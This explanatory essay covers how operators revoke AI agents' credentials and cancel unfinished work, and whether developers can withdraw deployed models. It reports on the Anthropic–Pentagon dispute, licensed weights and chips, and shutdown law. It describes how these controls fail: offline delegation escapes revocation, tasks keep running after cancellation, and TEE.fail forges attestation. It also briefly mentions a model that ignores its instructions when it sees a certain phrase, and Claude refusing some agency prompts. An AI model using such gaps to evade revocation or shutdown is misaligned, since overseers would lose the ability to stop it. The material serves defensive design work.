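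Cancelling a task may not stop it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other, both let a program request cancellation of a remote task. Zhu and Wang point out that an acknowledgement shows only that the other side accepted or attempted the cancellation, not that the work has stopped. They cite measurements by Sajjad Khan, who found tasks in agent frameworks that kept running after a cancellation or a timeout.

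### Why revoking one token misses them

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard OAuth 2.0 revocation command, which was designed for programs that discard their own tokens, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app.

The program sends one token to the authorization server. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then revokes it. If the token is a refresh token and the server can revoke access tokens, it should also revoke the access tokens that came from the same grant. If the token is an access token, the server may also revoke the matching refresh token but doesn't have to.

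One command can therefore cancel several tokens, but only those that the server links to the same grant. The catalogue credential stays valid because the supplier's own server issued it. The purchasing agent's credential also stays valid if it came from a separate grant. The command does not affect a message already in a queue or a seal already on hold.

The server's reply is also weak evidence that the right token was revoked. The server reports success even if the token it received was already invalid, so a desk that sent the wrong token would get the same answer. The standard doesn't define how to notify verifiers that check access tokens on their own. If the server is unavailable, the standard sensibly requires the program to assume the token still exists.

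### Credentials that an agent can narrow and pass on

Ideally, the maintenance agent would give the purchasing agent less power than it has itself. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a credential whose holder can do this without contacting the issuer. A *macaroon* consists of a serial number, a list of conditions and a signature. The service that issues it keeps a secret key, K, and computes the signature in a chain:

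s₀ = HMAC(K, serial number)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "work orders only, until 16:00")

HMAC is a keyed hash. Anyone who has the key can compute it, but nobody can practically work back from the result to the key. The maintenance agent receives s₁, and can use it as the key for another condition:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "pump parts only, until 12:00")

It gives the purchasing agent the serial number, both conditions and s₂, but not s₁. The purchasing agent can add more conditions in the same way. It can't remove the second condition, because it would need s₁ to produce a valid signature without it. When the purchasing agent makes a request, the service recomputes the chain from K and checks that every condition holds. Adding a condition took about 55 microseconds in a Python test.

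Only a service that knows K can check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can also create one. This makes macaroons a poor choice for isolated switch controllers, since a thief who extracted K from one controller could issue credentials for every controller that shared it. *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification* specifies a similar credential that uses public-key signatures. A controller can check a Biscuit with the issuer's public key, which can't be used to create new ones.

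With either kind, the agent could pass a narrower credential to a colleague's tablet by short-range radio while both are in the basement. The desk wouldn't know the new credential existed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, describes revocation in such systems as "largely unsolved". If a user revokes the first agent, there is no clear and immediate way to extend the revocation to the chain of credentials that agents have already passed on offline.

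This is a serious problem if the desk has to notify every holder, but often it only needs to notify the verifiers. All macaroons derived from the same original contain its serial number. Birgisson and colleagues note that a service can keep its keys in a database and revoke a macaroon by deleting one row. Every macaroon derived from it then fails, wherever it is. But this also stops sub-agents the desk wanted to keep.

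Biscuits allow more selective revocation. Each holder adds its restrictions in a new block, and according to the Biscuit library's documentation on Docs.rs, each block has its own revocation identifier. If a verifier refuses the identifier of the block that created the purchasing agent's credential, it rejects that credential and everything derived from it. Other credentials derived from the same original still work.

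UCAN, another specification for chains of permissions, lets whoever issued a link in the chain revoke that link. Revocations are permanent, so a list of them only grows, and devices can safely store it and pass it to one another. An issuer who revokes a link by mistake creates a new delegation. These rules would suit the list that technicians carry to the isolated controller.

Some limits work without a list. Since nobody can remove a condition, a one-hour expiry on the original also applies to every copy. The copies also share the original's action budget, as long as the controller counts actions by the original's serial number and not separately for each copy.

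A macaroon can also require fresh proof from another server, such as a recent statement from the desk. Like Must-Staple, this requirement would cut off an honest sub-agent in the basement as well as a revoked one.

The OpenID Foundation's paper describes a more centralised alternative, in which the agent asks an authorization server for each narrower token. This simplifies revocation because the server controls every token it issues, but it adds a delay and requires a connection. The purchasing agent is always online, so the company can use this method for it and keep offline delegation for low-risk permissions such as reading records.

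### Revoking a chain of agents

*OAuth 2.0 Agent Authorization Explicit Revocation* (Chen and Su, 2026) proposes a revocation command that names an agent instead of a token. The request includes the agent's identifier, a reason, and a *cascade depth*. A depth of 0 revokes only that agent, and −1 also revokes all its sub-agents, however long the chain. The proposal also allows suspending an agent for a set time or removing only some of its permissions.

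The reply lists what the server revoked and any failures. In Chen and Su's example, the server revokes one agent, three sub-agents and 15 tokens, then reports the request as "completed". That is much more informative than the reply under RFC 7009, but the proposal doesn't define how verifiers would be notified of the revocation. A gateway that wasn't notified could keep accepting the tokens, as the stranded gateways did in the relay experiment. The proposal also doesn't explain how the server would find the sub-agents, and the server would have no record of any that received their credentials offline.

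The proposal is at an early stage. Chen and Su of China Mobile published it in April 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. Its name shows that it was an individual submission that the OAuth working group had not adopted. Its security section contains only "TBD", and the draft was due to expire on 29 October 2026 unless a newer version replaced it.

### A worker with two authorities

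Unlimited cascades can also stop valid work. Suppose the company's safety department uses the same purchasing agent to buy fire extinguishers. If the desk revokes the maintenance agent and all its sub-agents, the safety department loses its purchasing agent too.

*VERA* (2026) avoids this by treating delegations as arrows in a graph. An agent keeps its permission as long as at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from an authority. Let G be the graph and e the arrow that the desk removes. The agents to revoke are then

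reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

These are the agents that some authority could reach before the removal but no authority can reach after it. The maintenance agent is one of them, but the purchasing agent isn't, because the safety department's arrow still leads to it.

*VERA* also describes the opposite error. If the purchasing agent has delegated to an agent at the supplier, a cascade that covers only the company's own register does not reach the supplier's agent.

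Deciding which agents may continue still leaves the jobs they have already accepted. If the purchasing agent carries on unchanged, it may complete a purchase that only the revoked maintenance agent had authority to request. Zhu and Wang therefore record two things for each job: every set of permissions that would be enough to justify it, and the set that it actually uses. Applied to the purchasing agent, their rules give these results when the desk withdraws the maintenance permission:

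| Job | Permission it needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pump seal | Maintenance | Stop |
| Fire extinguishers | Safety | Continue |
| Machine guard, ordered under the maintenance permission | Maintenance or safety | Continue only after switching to the safety permission |
| Emergency pump | Maintenance and safety together | Stop |

For the machine guard order, the system must make a new authorization decision under the safety department's current permission and switch the job to it in a single step. It isn't enough that the department could have approved the order. The job must stay the same so that the purchasing agent can't use the switch to order something larger.

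### Retiring a permission at every service

Zhu and Wang's protocol handles the rest of the unfinished work. It starts from the *root permission*, the original grant from which the others derive. For the maintenance agent, it would work as follows:

1. **Retire the root permission.** The desk's ledger marks the current version of the permission as retired. From then on, nobody can use that version to issue, pass on or enlarge a permission. In the same step, the ledger fixes the list of services to check and of messages that are still in transit.
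2. **Put a barrier at each service that can still act.** These include the purchasing server, the payment queue, the email scheduler and the supplier. Once its barrier is in place, a service refuses any action that relies on the retired version. It also issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted earlier.
3. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message has a unique number and must have exactly one recorded outcome. Either a known task accepted it, a barrier rejected it, or it expired under a deadline that the system enforces.
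4. **Certify the result.** Each service signs a report, and a separate verifier checks that the reports are complete and agree with one another.

The first step, retiring the permission, doesn't stop work already under way. If the desk retires the permission at 08:30 and the payment service installs its barrier at 08:32, the deposit can still go through at 08:31. Each service uses the order of events in its own log to determine what came first, so the services' clocks don't have to agree.

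The third step is necessary because every service can correctly report that it has no work left while a message is still on its way. The purchasing server might send a payment request and then report an empty outgoing queue. If the payment service reports an empty incoming queue a moment before the request arrives, both reports are correct, but the payment can still happen. Counting messages isn't enough either, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in the total.

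The verifier can return three results. "Quiescent" means that the retired permission can't cause any new action at the listed services. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier found something still active, such as an unfinished purchase. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for example because the supplier's server doesn't respond. A timeout never changes an indeterminate result to quiescent.

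An expiry date differs from a timeout because the verifier that would carry out the action enforces the expiry date. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence if the time source is trustworthy and the largest possible clock error is known. The desk can therefore wait for the agent's switch credential to expire, as with any lease.

The desk still doesn't know which commands the isolated controller accepted before the credential expired. Under Zhu and Wang's rules, a full certificate would need receipts for those commands, so it would have to wait until a technician brought back the controller's log. One of the commands might be to switch off another pump at 14:00. Expiry stops it only if the controller checks the permission again then. A restart that prevents a flood should be an exception, as with other unfinished operations.

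Heartbeats don't solve this problem either. In the test with 49 agents, every sub-agent lost access within seconds after the root stopped, but losing access prevents only new requests. A payment that a service has already accepted can still go ahead.

### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol with 17 cases on a local ledger. In the most informative ones, a worker program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

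| What the controlling program did | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Both actions went through |
| Cancelled the task and retired the root permission | 1 | The action went through |
| Cancelled, retired the permission and installed the barrier | 2 | The barrier stopped both |

The barrier also stopped the action after the ledger restarted and when a second program tried to use an outdated copy of the ledger. In another case, a job was switched to a second authority's current permission and allowed to continue. Two cases that lacked evidence from a service ended as "indeterminate".

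All 17 cases had the expected outcome, and a separately written checking program agreed on each. Zhu and Wang then altered the recorded traces in 44 ways, for example by moving a message's sending time to after the permission had ended. The checker rejected all 44 altered traces, even though Zhu and Wang had recomputed the hashes each time so that it couldn't detect the changes from a mismatch.

The three-way comparison is good evidence that the barrier stops late actions, because the worker had scheduled the same action each time. The 17 out of 17 result isn't a success rate for real systems, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and their expected outcomes, and the actions were only entries in a local record. The tests used labels such as MCP and A2A for types of service but contacted no real services.

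The protocol requires each of those services to be able to list its unfinished work, install a barrier and issue receipts. Zhu and Wang prove that the certificate is correct if these and several other conditions hold, including that the list of services is complete. If the company forgot that the agent could also order parts by email, the certificate could be wrong. If a supplier offers none of these functions, every result would be "indeterminate", so in practice the company may have to send all purchases through its own server, which can refuse them.

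### When the tablet reconnects

Suppose the tablet comes back into range at 16:00, seven and a half hours after the desk revoked the agent's permissions. Zhu and Wang's work supports parts of what should happen next, and the rest is inference:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Check the agent's status before it acts | Zhu and Wang's rules for offline agents |
| Submit the record of offline actions | Inference from the receipts their protocol requires |
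| Review those actions and undo some | Inference, except that undoing needs its own permission |
| Identify what nobody can undo | Zhu and Wang name the main kinds, and listing each case is inference |

In their work on agents that modify themselves, Zhu and Wang consider a sub-agent that was offline when the authority revoked its parent's permissions and may still hold a credential that looks valid. Their system checks the whole chain of permissions at the sub-agent's next action, and either refuses the action or quarantines the sub-agent until the system has current evidence.

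When the network returns, the tablet must therefore check the agent's status with the desk before uploading its stored work orders, whereas ordinary software might send them immediately. The company's server should make the same check, since a thief could alter the tablet's software. If the server can't reach the desk, it should store the orders without acting on them.

Next, the tablet should submit a record of everything the agent did offline, including the permission it used for each action and any credentials it passed on. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, nobody can change an entry in the middle without breaking the chain. But someone who controls the tablet could delete the latest entries or write a new chain, so the desk should compare the record with the controller's log when a technician brings it back.

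The record may show sub-agents that the desk didn't know about. If the agent gave a credential to a colleague's tablet while in the basement, the desk should revoke that credential and ask for that tablet's record too.

The desk then has to decide which actions to review. If it revoked the permissions because a customer cancelled a contract at 08:30, the review can start from 08:30. The agent could not have known about the change, and much of its later work may be worth keeping. If the desk revoked them because someone had tampered with the agent, the review should go back to the last time the desk had good reason to trust the agent, which could be days before anyone noticed the tampering.

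Zhu and Wang treat undoing an action as a separate task that needs its own permission, so the revoked agent shouldn't reverse its own work. The desk can give the job to a person or another agent, who should check the current situation first, since a technician may still be repairing a pump that the agent switched off.

Some effects will remain whatever the desk does:

| What the agent did after 08:30 | What the desk can reverse | What remains |
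|---|---|---|
| Wrote 36 work orders | Orders that nobody has acted on | Work already done at the site |
| Switched off a pump | The position of the switch | The hours without the pump |
| Passed on a credential | Its future use | Whatever the other agent did with it |
| Read 30 customer records | Nothing | Anything copied or learned from them |

If someone compromised the agent, revoking its credentials isn't enough. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that the agent may still be registered with other services that trust it. It recommends deleting the agent's identity everywhere and transferring or shutting down anything the agent owns, such as the seal on hold at the supplier. The tablet's next agent should then start with a new identity and new credentials. The desk can do nothing about the customer records except work out which ones the agent opened and tell the customers concerned.

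## Can a developer withdraw a model that runs on someone else's machine?

The operations desk can revoke an agent's permissions and cancel its unfinished work without changing the model. But the developer may want to withdraw the model itself, either because a certain phrase in a document makes it ignore its instructions or because a customer is using it in a way the contract forbids. A developer that hosts the model can stop answering requests. The model on the maintenance agent's tablet, however, is a file of *weights*, the numbers that training produced, and anyone with the file and a suitable computer can run it.

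### From automatic updates to downloadable files

Developers keep the most control over models that come with a phone or browser. Chrome, for example, can download Gemini Nano, a small Google model that runs on the user's own computer and does tasks such as summarising text. Google updates the model through the same system that delivers CRLSets, so it can send a replacement or stop Chrome from using the model. A company can also turn the model off on the computers it manages.

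Gemini Nano works offline, so a laptop that never reconnects can keep using it. Chrome deletes the model without any message from Google if the disk is nearly full. A browser maker could also have the browser delete the model after a set time without contact, such as 30 days, though some honest users would then lose it on a long trip.

Banks and government agencies sometimes run a licensed model on *air-gapped* servers, which have no connection to outside networks. If the developer wants to withdraw the model, it can refuse to supply new versions or go to court. The installed version keeps running unless the developer built in a licence that expires.

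The developer has least control over weights that anyone can download. It can take down its own copy, ask other websites to do the same, and end a user's legal right to use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for instance, requires users to delete the model if Meta terminates the licence because they broke its terms, but Meta can't delete the model from their computers itself.

| Where the model runs | Who can disable it | When it stops by itself after losing contact |
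|---|---|---|
| Phone or browser with automatic updates | The maker, at the next connection, or the device's owner | Never, unless the maker set a time limit |
| A customer's isolated servers | The customer | Never, unless the developer built in an expiring licence |
| Any computer with downloaded weights | Whoever holds that copy | Never |

Whichever kind of model the tablet runs, the desk can still end its access to the switch by not renewing its credential, even if the model keeps running for years.

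### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense was partly about whether a developer can disable a model on a customer's isolated network. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use it for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop those two limits.

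On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had the company designated a "supply chain risk", which excludes a supplier from sensitive military systems.

Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security* quotes a court filing in which the Pentagon argued that Anthropic "could attempt to disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour before or during a military operation if the company decided that the military was crossing its red lines. In a declaration on 17 March, Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would do so.

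Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's classified networks, Newsday reported. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes evidence that once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, the company can't "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what users ask. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The limits on surveillance and weapons exist only in the contract, and Anthropic has no technical means to enforce them.

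An Anthropic executive gave this evidence, but the government had strong reason to challenge it and produced nothing to contradict it. A week after his first declaration, Michael submitted a second that no longer mentioned a shutdown and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update.

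A poisoned update differs from a remote switch because the customer has to install it. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use, though tests can miss a fault that appears only in rare circumstances. But Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, pointed out that many defence suppliers could hide unwanted functions in an update. The customer can avoid the risk by keeping the old version, but that model will become increasingly outdated.

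A developer keeps some control over a model on an isolated server, because a model trained to refuse certain tasks will still refuse them without a connection. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the appeals court's observation that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. Lin's order describes one such case from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and the model refused some prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. However, a developer has to decide on these refusals before delivery, so they can't be used to revoke anything later.

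The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that an open disagreement over contract terms was no reason to expect sabotage. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation made under a different law.

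The appeals court's decision didn't depend on a remote switch. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas set that concern aside and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The law covers suppliers that might "manipulate" a system or "deny" its use, and the majority's main legal step was to hold that neither word requires hostile intent, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading could make ordinary licence terms count as a security risk.

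The Pentagon has a serious case even if the developer can't switch the model off. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander can't easily plan to use a model whose permitted uses are still in dispute. This supports choosing another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but she objected to the much broader penalties.

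On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take it. The designation that the appeals judges upheld remains in place unless the full court changes the result.

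Meanwhile the Pentagon, a customer, was withdrawing Claude itself and gave its offices 180 days to remove it. A source close to Palantir, which hosts Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping one model for another is simple, but that reviewing the replacement's security and teaching staff to recognise its particular mistakes are slow.

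### Weights that need a licence

Claude Gov evidently had no expiring licence, since Anthropic couldn't shut it down. A developer that wants one can use a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. The system could work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file.
2. The customer's server starts the developer's software inside the protected area. The processor signs a statement that identifies this software, a step called *attestation*.
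3. The developer checks the statement. If the customer is still entitled to the model, the developer sends back the decryption key, locked so that only that protected area can open it, with a licence for 30 days.
4. The software decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model.
5. After 30 days it erases the key and the decrypted weights, and the customer has to request a new licence.

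None of this needs a network connection. An employee can carry the signed statement out of an isolated building on a memory stick and bring the licence back the same way. The developer revokes the model by refusing the next request, so the longest exposure window is 30 days. Like the switch controller, the server needs a trustworthy clock and a counter that only goes up.

The design relies on the strong assumption that the customer, who owns the building and the machine, can't read the protected memory or steal the processor's signing key. In October 2025, academic researchers published *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the keys that an Intel server uses for attestation. With such a key, a customer could forge the statement in step 2 and receive the decryption key on an ordinary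 computer.

Weights are easy to copy, so once somebody extracts them from one customer, the licence no longer restricts anyone who gets the leaked copy. If a developer has 200 customers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of having the weights extracted, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18%.

The components needed to withdraw a model from someone else's machine are already on sale. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a protected mode, and in 2025 Google announced that customers could run its Gemini models on their own servers with Nvidia chips that protect the weights and the customer's data. These products are mainly meant to prevent theft and spying. Adding an expiry date is a small technical step, but customers would have to accept that their supplier can switch off a system they depend on.

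### Chips that need a licence

Another approach is to license the chip instead of the model. In January 2024 Aarne, Fist and Withers proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), and Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described a similar mechanism, which they called *offline licensing*. Their main concern was smuggling. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and a smuggled chip would be worth much less if it stopped working without a licence.

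Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a version that chip makers could install through a *firmware* update, meaning an update to the basic software that starts and controls the chip. Each licence is a small signed file that names one chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain amount of computation. It works as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it looks in its storage for an unused licence.
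2. It checks that the regulator signed the licence, that the licence names this chip, and that its number is higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
3. It permanently records the number and adds the licence's allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence.
5. If it finds none, it refuses to compute until somebody supplies one.

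The meter counts *clock cycles*, the steps in which a chip does its work. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ of them, which a chip running at 1.75 billion cycles a second would use up in 6.6 days. The licence is therefore an action budget, and it would last about three years if the owner used the chip for one hour a week.

The regulator can license air-gapped chips without connecting to them. The owner collects the chips' identity numbers and sends them to the regulator, by email if necessary. The regulator checks the application, signs the licences and returns them, and the owner carries the files to the isolated machines.

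Much of the design is meant to prevent cheating. The chip rejects firmware from before the licensing rule, just as the tablet rejects old policies. To prevent owners from using a licence twice, Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's *fuses*, tiny switches that can change only once. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses one fuse, a chip with 100 fuses needs licences that last about 18 days each to cover five years of continuous use. With only 20 fuses, each licence must last about three months, so revocation is slower.

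An owner who expected to lose approval could also save up licences. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after the chip provides signed evidence that it has used its earlier ones. But honest owners also need a reserve, because in the basic design a chip loses the rest of its current licence when it loses power. An isolated data centre with no spare licences could stay down after a power cut until somebody brought new ones.

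Physical attacks are harder to prevent. Someone with the right equipment might stop the meter from counting or disable the part that halts the chip. Petrie accepts this risk for a firmware version because such attacks may be expensive and hard to repeat on thousands of chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also proposes periodic authorisation for chips. It similarly treats firmware measures as a way to reduce the number of working smuggled chips, not to replace export controls.

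Petrie and others have since proposed *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*. A separate secure processor would sit next to the AI chip and check its work against a set of rules, and a tamper-resistant case would enclose both. Signed updates could change the rules, so the same hardware could enforce a limit on large training runs one year and a licence the next. The design would be more secure and precise than a firmware meter, but it needs new hardware, which takes years to reach data centres.

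Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year. Nvidia's documentation indicated that the H100 already had the most important security features, though Petrie couldn't tell how much protected storage was free. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still described research on licensing AI chips as "nascent" and listed basic open questions, including what the meter should count and how to check licences across hundreds of thousands of chips. Intel, however, already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

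Chip licences are the only proposal here that could affect weights people have already downloaded. But Petrie's meter can't distinguish one model from another, so a regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous model would also have to stop everything else on the same chip. Owners could move the model to older chips that don't need licences, and a model small enough for the maintenance agent's tablet wouldn't need a data-centre chip.

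### Objections to remote switches

A switch that can disable thousands of machines is dangerous in the wrong hands, but the danger depends on how the switch works. If machines obey a signed shutdown command, a thief who steals the signing key can stop them all. If machines need renewable licences to keep running, a thief with the key can end the regulator's control by issuing unlimited licences, but can't directly stop any machine. To stop every machine, an attacker would have to prevent the regulator from issuing licences, for example by destroying its key or its computers, and then wait for the current licences to expire.

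Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, such as two out of three. A thief would then need more than one key to create a licence, and regulators could still issue licences if one key were lost. Requiring all three signatures would protect better against theft, but any one regulator could then halt every chip by refusing to sign.

This arrangement helps less against an honest mistake, because all the regulators may act on the same wrong information. A software fault could also reject valid licences on every chip at once, much as Firefox rejected valid add-ons. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare false alarms add up. If each chip falsely detects tampering once in a million hours, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have a false alarm about every four days. One stopped chip can interrupt a training run that uses them all. Spare licences and long licence periods give people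 time to fix a fault in issuing licences, but don't help if the chip itself has wrongly shut down.

Owners also lose control of equipment they have paid for. They may have to tell a regulator where their chips are and what they use them for, and they can't freely change the firmware. Petrie argues that periodic licences are less intrusive than giving a regulator remote access. Some customers would gain, because governments might let them buy chips that export rules would otherwise deny them. That reply works for a buyer who has a choice, but it is much weaker for someone who already owns a chip and must accept the new firmware to keep the warranty, which is one of the incentives Petrie suggests.

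The hardest objection is that whoever controls the switch can use it as leverage. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would have this power. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the supply chain label, or with a law that could compel it to supply Claude without its restrictions. If the government had also issued licences for the company's chips, it would have had another threat. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that giving regulators too much power over chips could restrict legitimate business and personal freedom. They suggest that several parties could issue licences jointly. This might work between countries that don't trust one another, but within one country the agencies that sign may all answer to the same president.

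A longer licence reduces this leverage because the customer has more time to find a replacement. The Pentagon allowed six months to replace Claude. If Claude had needed a 90-day licence, renewed just before the dispute peaked, Anthropic could have let it expire about three months before the Pentagon expected to finish. Anthropic had offered to help with a transition, but the Pentagon would have been relying on its goodwill. A 180-day licence would have removed most of that leverage, but it would also have let a model with a dangerous flaw run for up to 180 days after Anthropic tried to withdraw it.

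The developer and customer could partly avoid this conflict by giving spare licences to an independent trustee. The contract might require the trustee to release them if the two sides disagree about terms, but to withhold them if outside experts confirm a serious safety fault. This would protect the customer in a commercial dispute and still let the developer withdraw a dangerous model. But the trustee would become another target for thieves and governments, and the experts would have to decide quickly.

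A licence that expires with a few months' notice seems reasonable for an ordinary business tool. It is much harder to justify for a model that helps run a hospital or a power grid, where a wrongful shutdown could do more harm than the flaw it was meant to contain. In those settings, the customer should control the shutdown, and the developer should have a reliable way to warn the customer.

### What the law asks

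California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required a shutdown capability for the largest models. Before training a model that cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024.

The bill defined a full shutdown as ending the model's training and the operation of all copies and modified versions "controlled by a developer". That definition would not have covered weights that strangers had downloaded, and it probably would not have covered a copy like the Pentagon's, which the developer can't access. The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

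The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets two relevant duties for *high-risk* systems, which include AI used as a safety component in water or electricity supplies. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The people using the system control this switch, and the article doesn't require a remote one. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. A recall can mean getting the system back, taking it out of service or disabling it.

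The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both duties. The EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Separate rules cover general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini. Their providers have had duties under the Act since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. A provider can comply fully when the model is on its own servers. If people have already downloaded the weights, the provider can stop distributing them and ask users to delete their copies, but neither it nor the Commission can check a computer that is offline.
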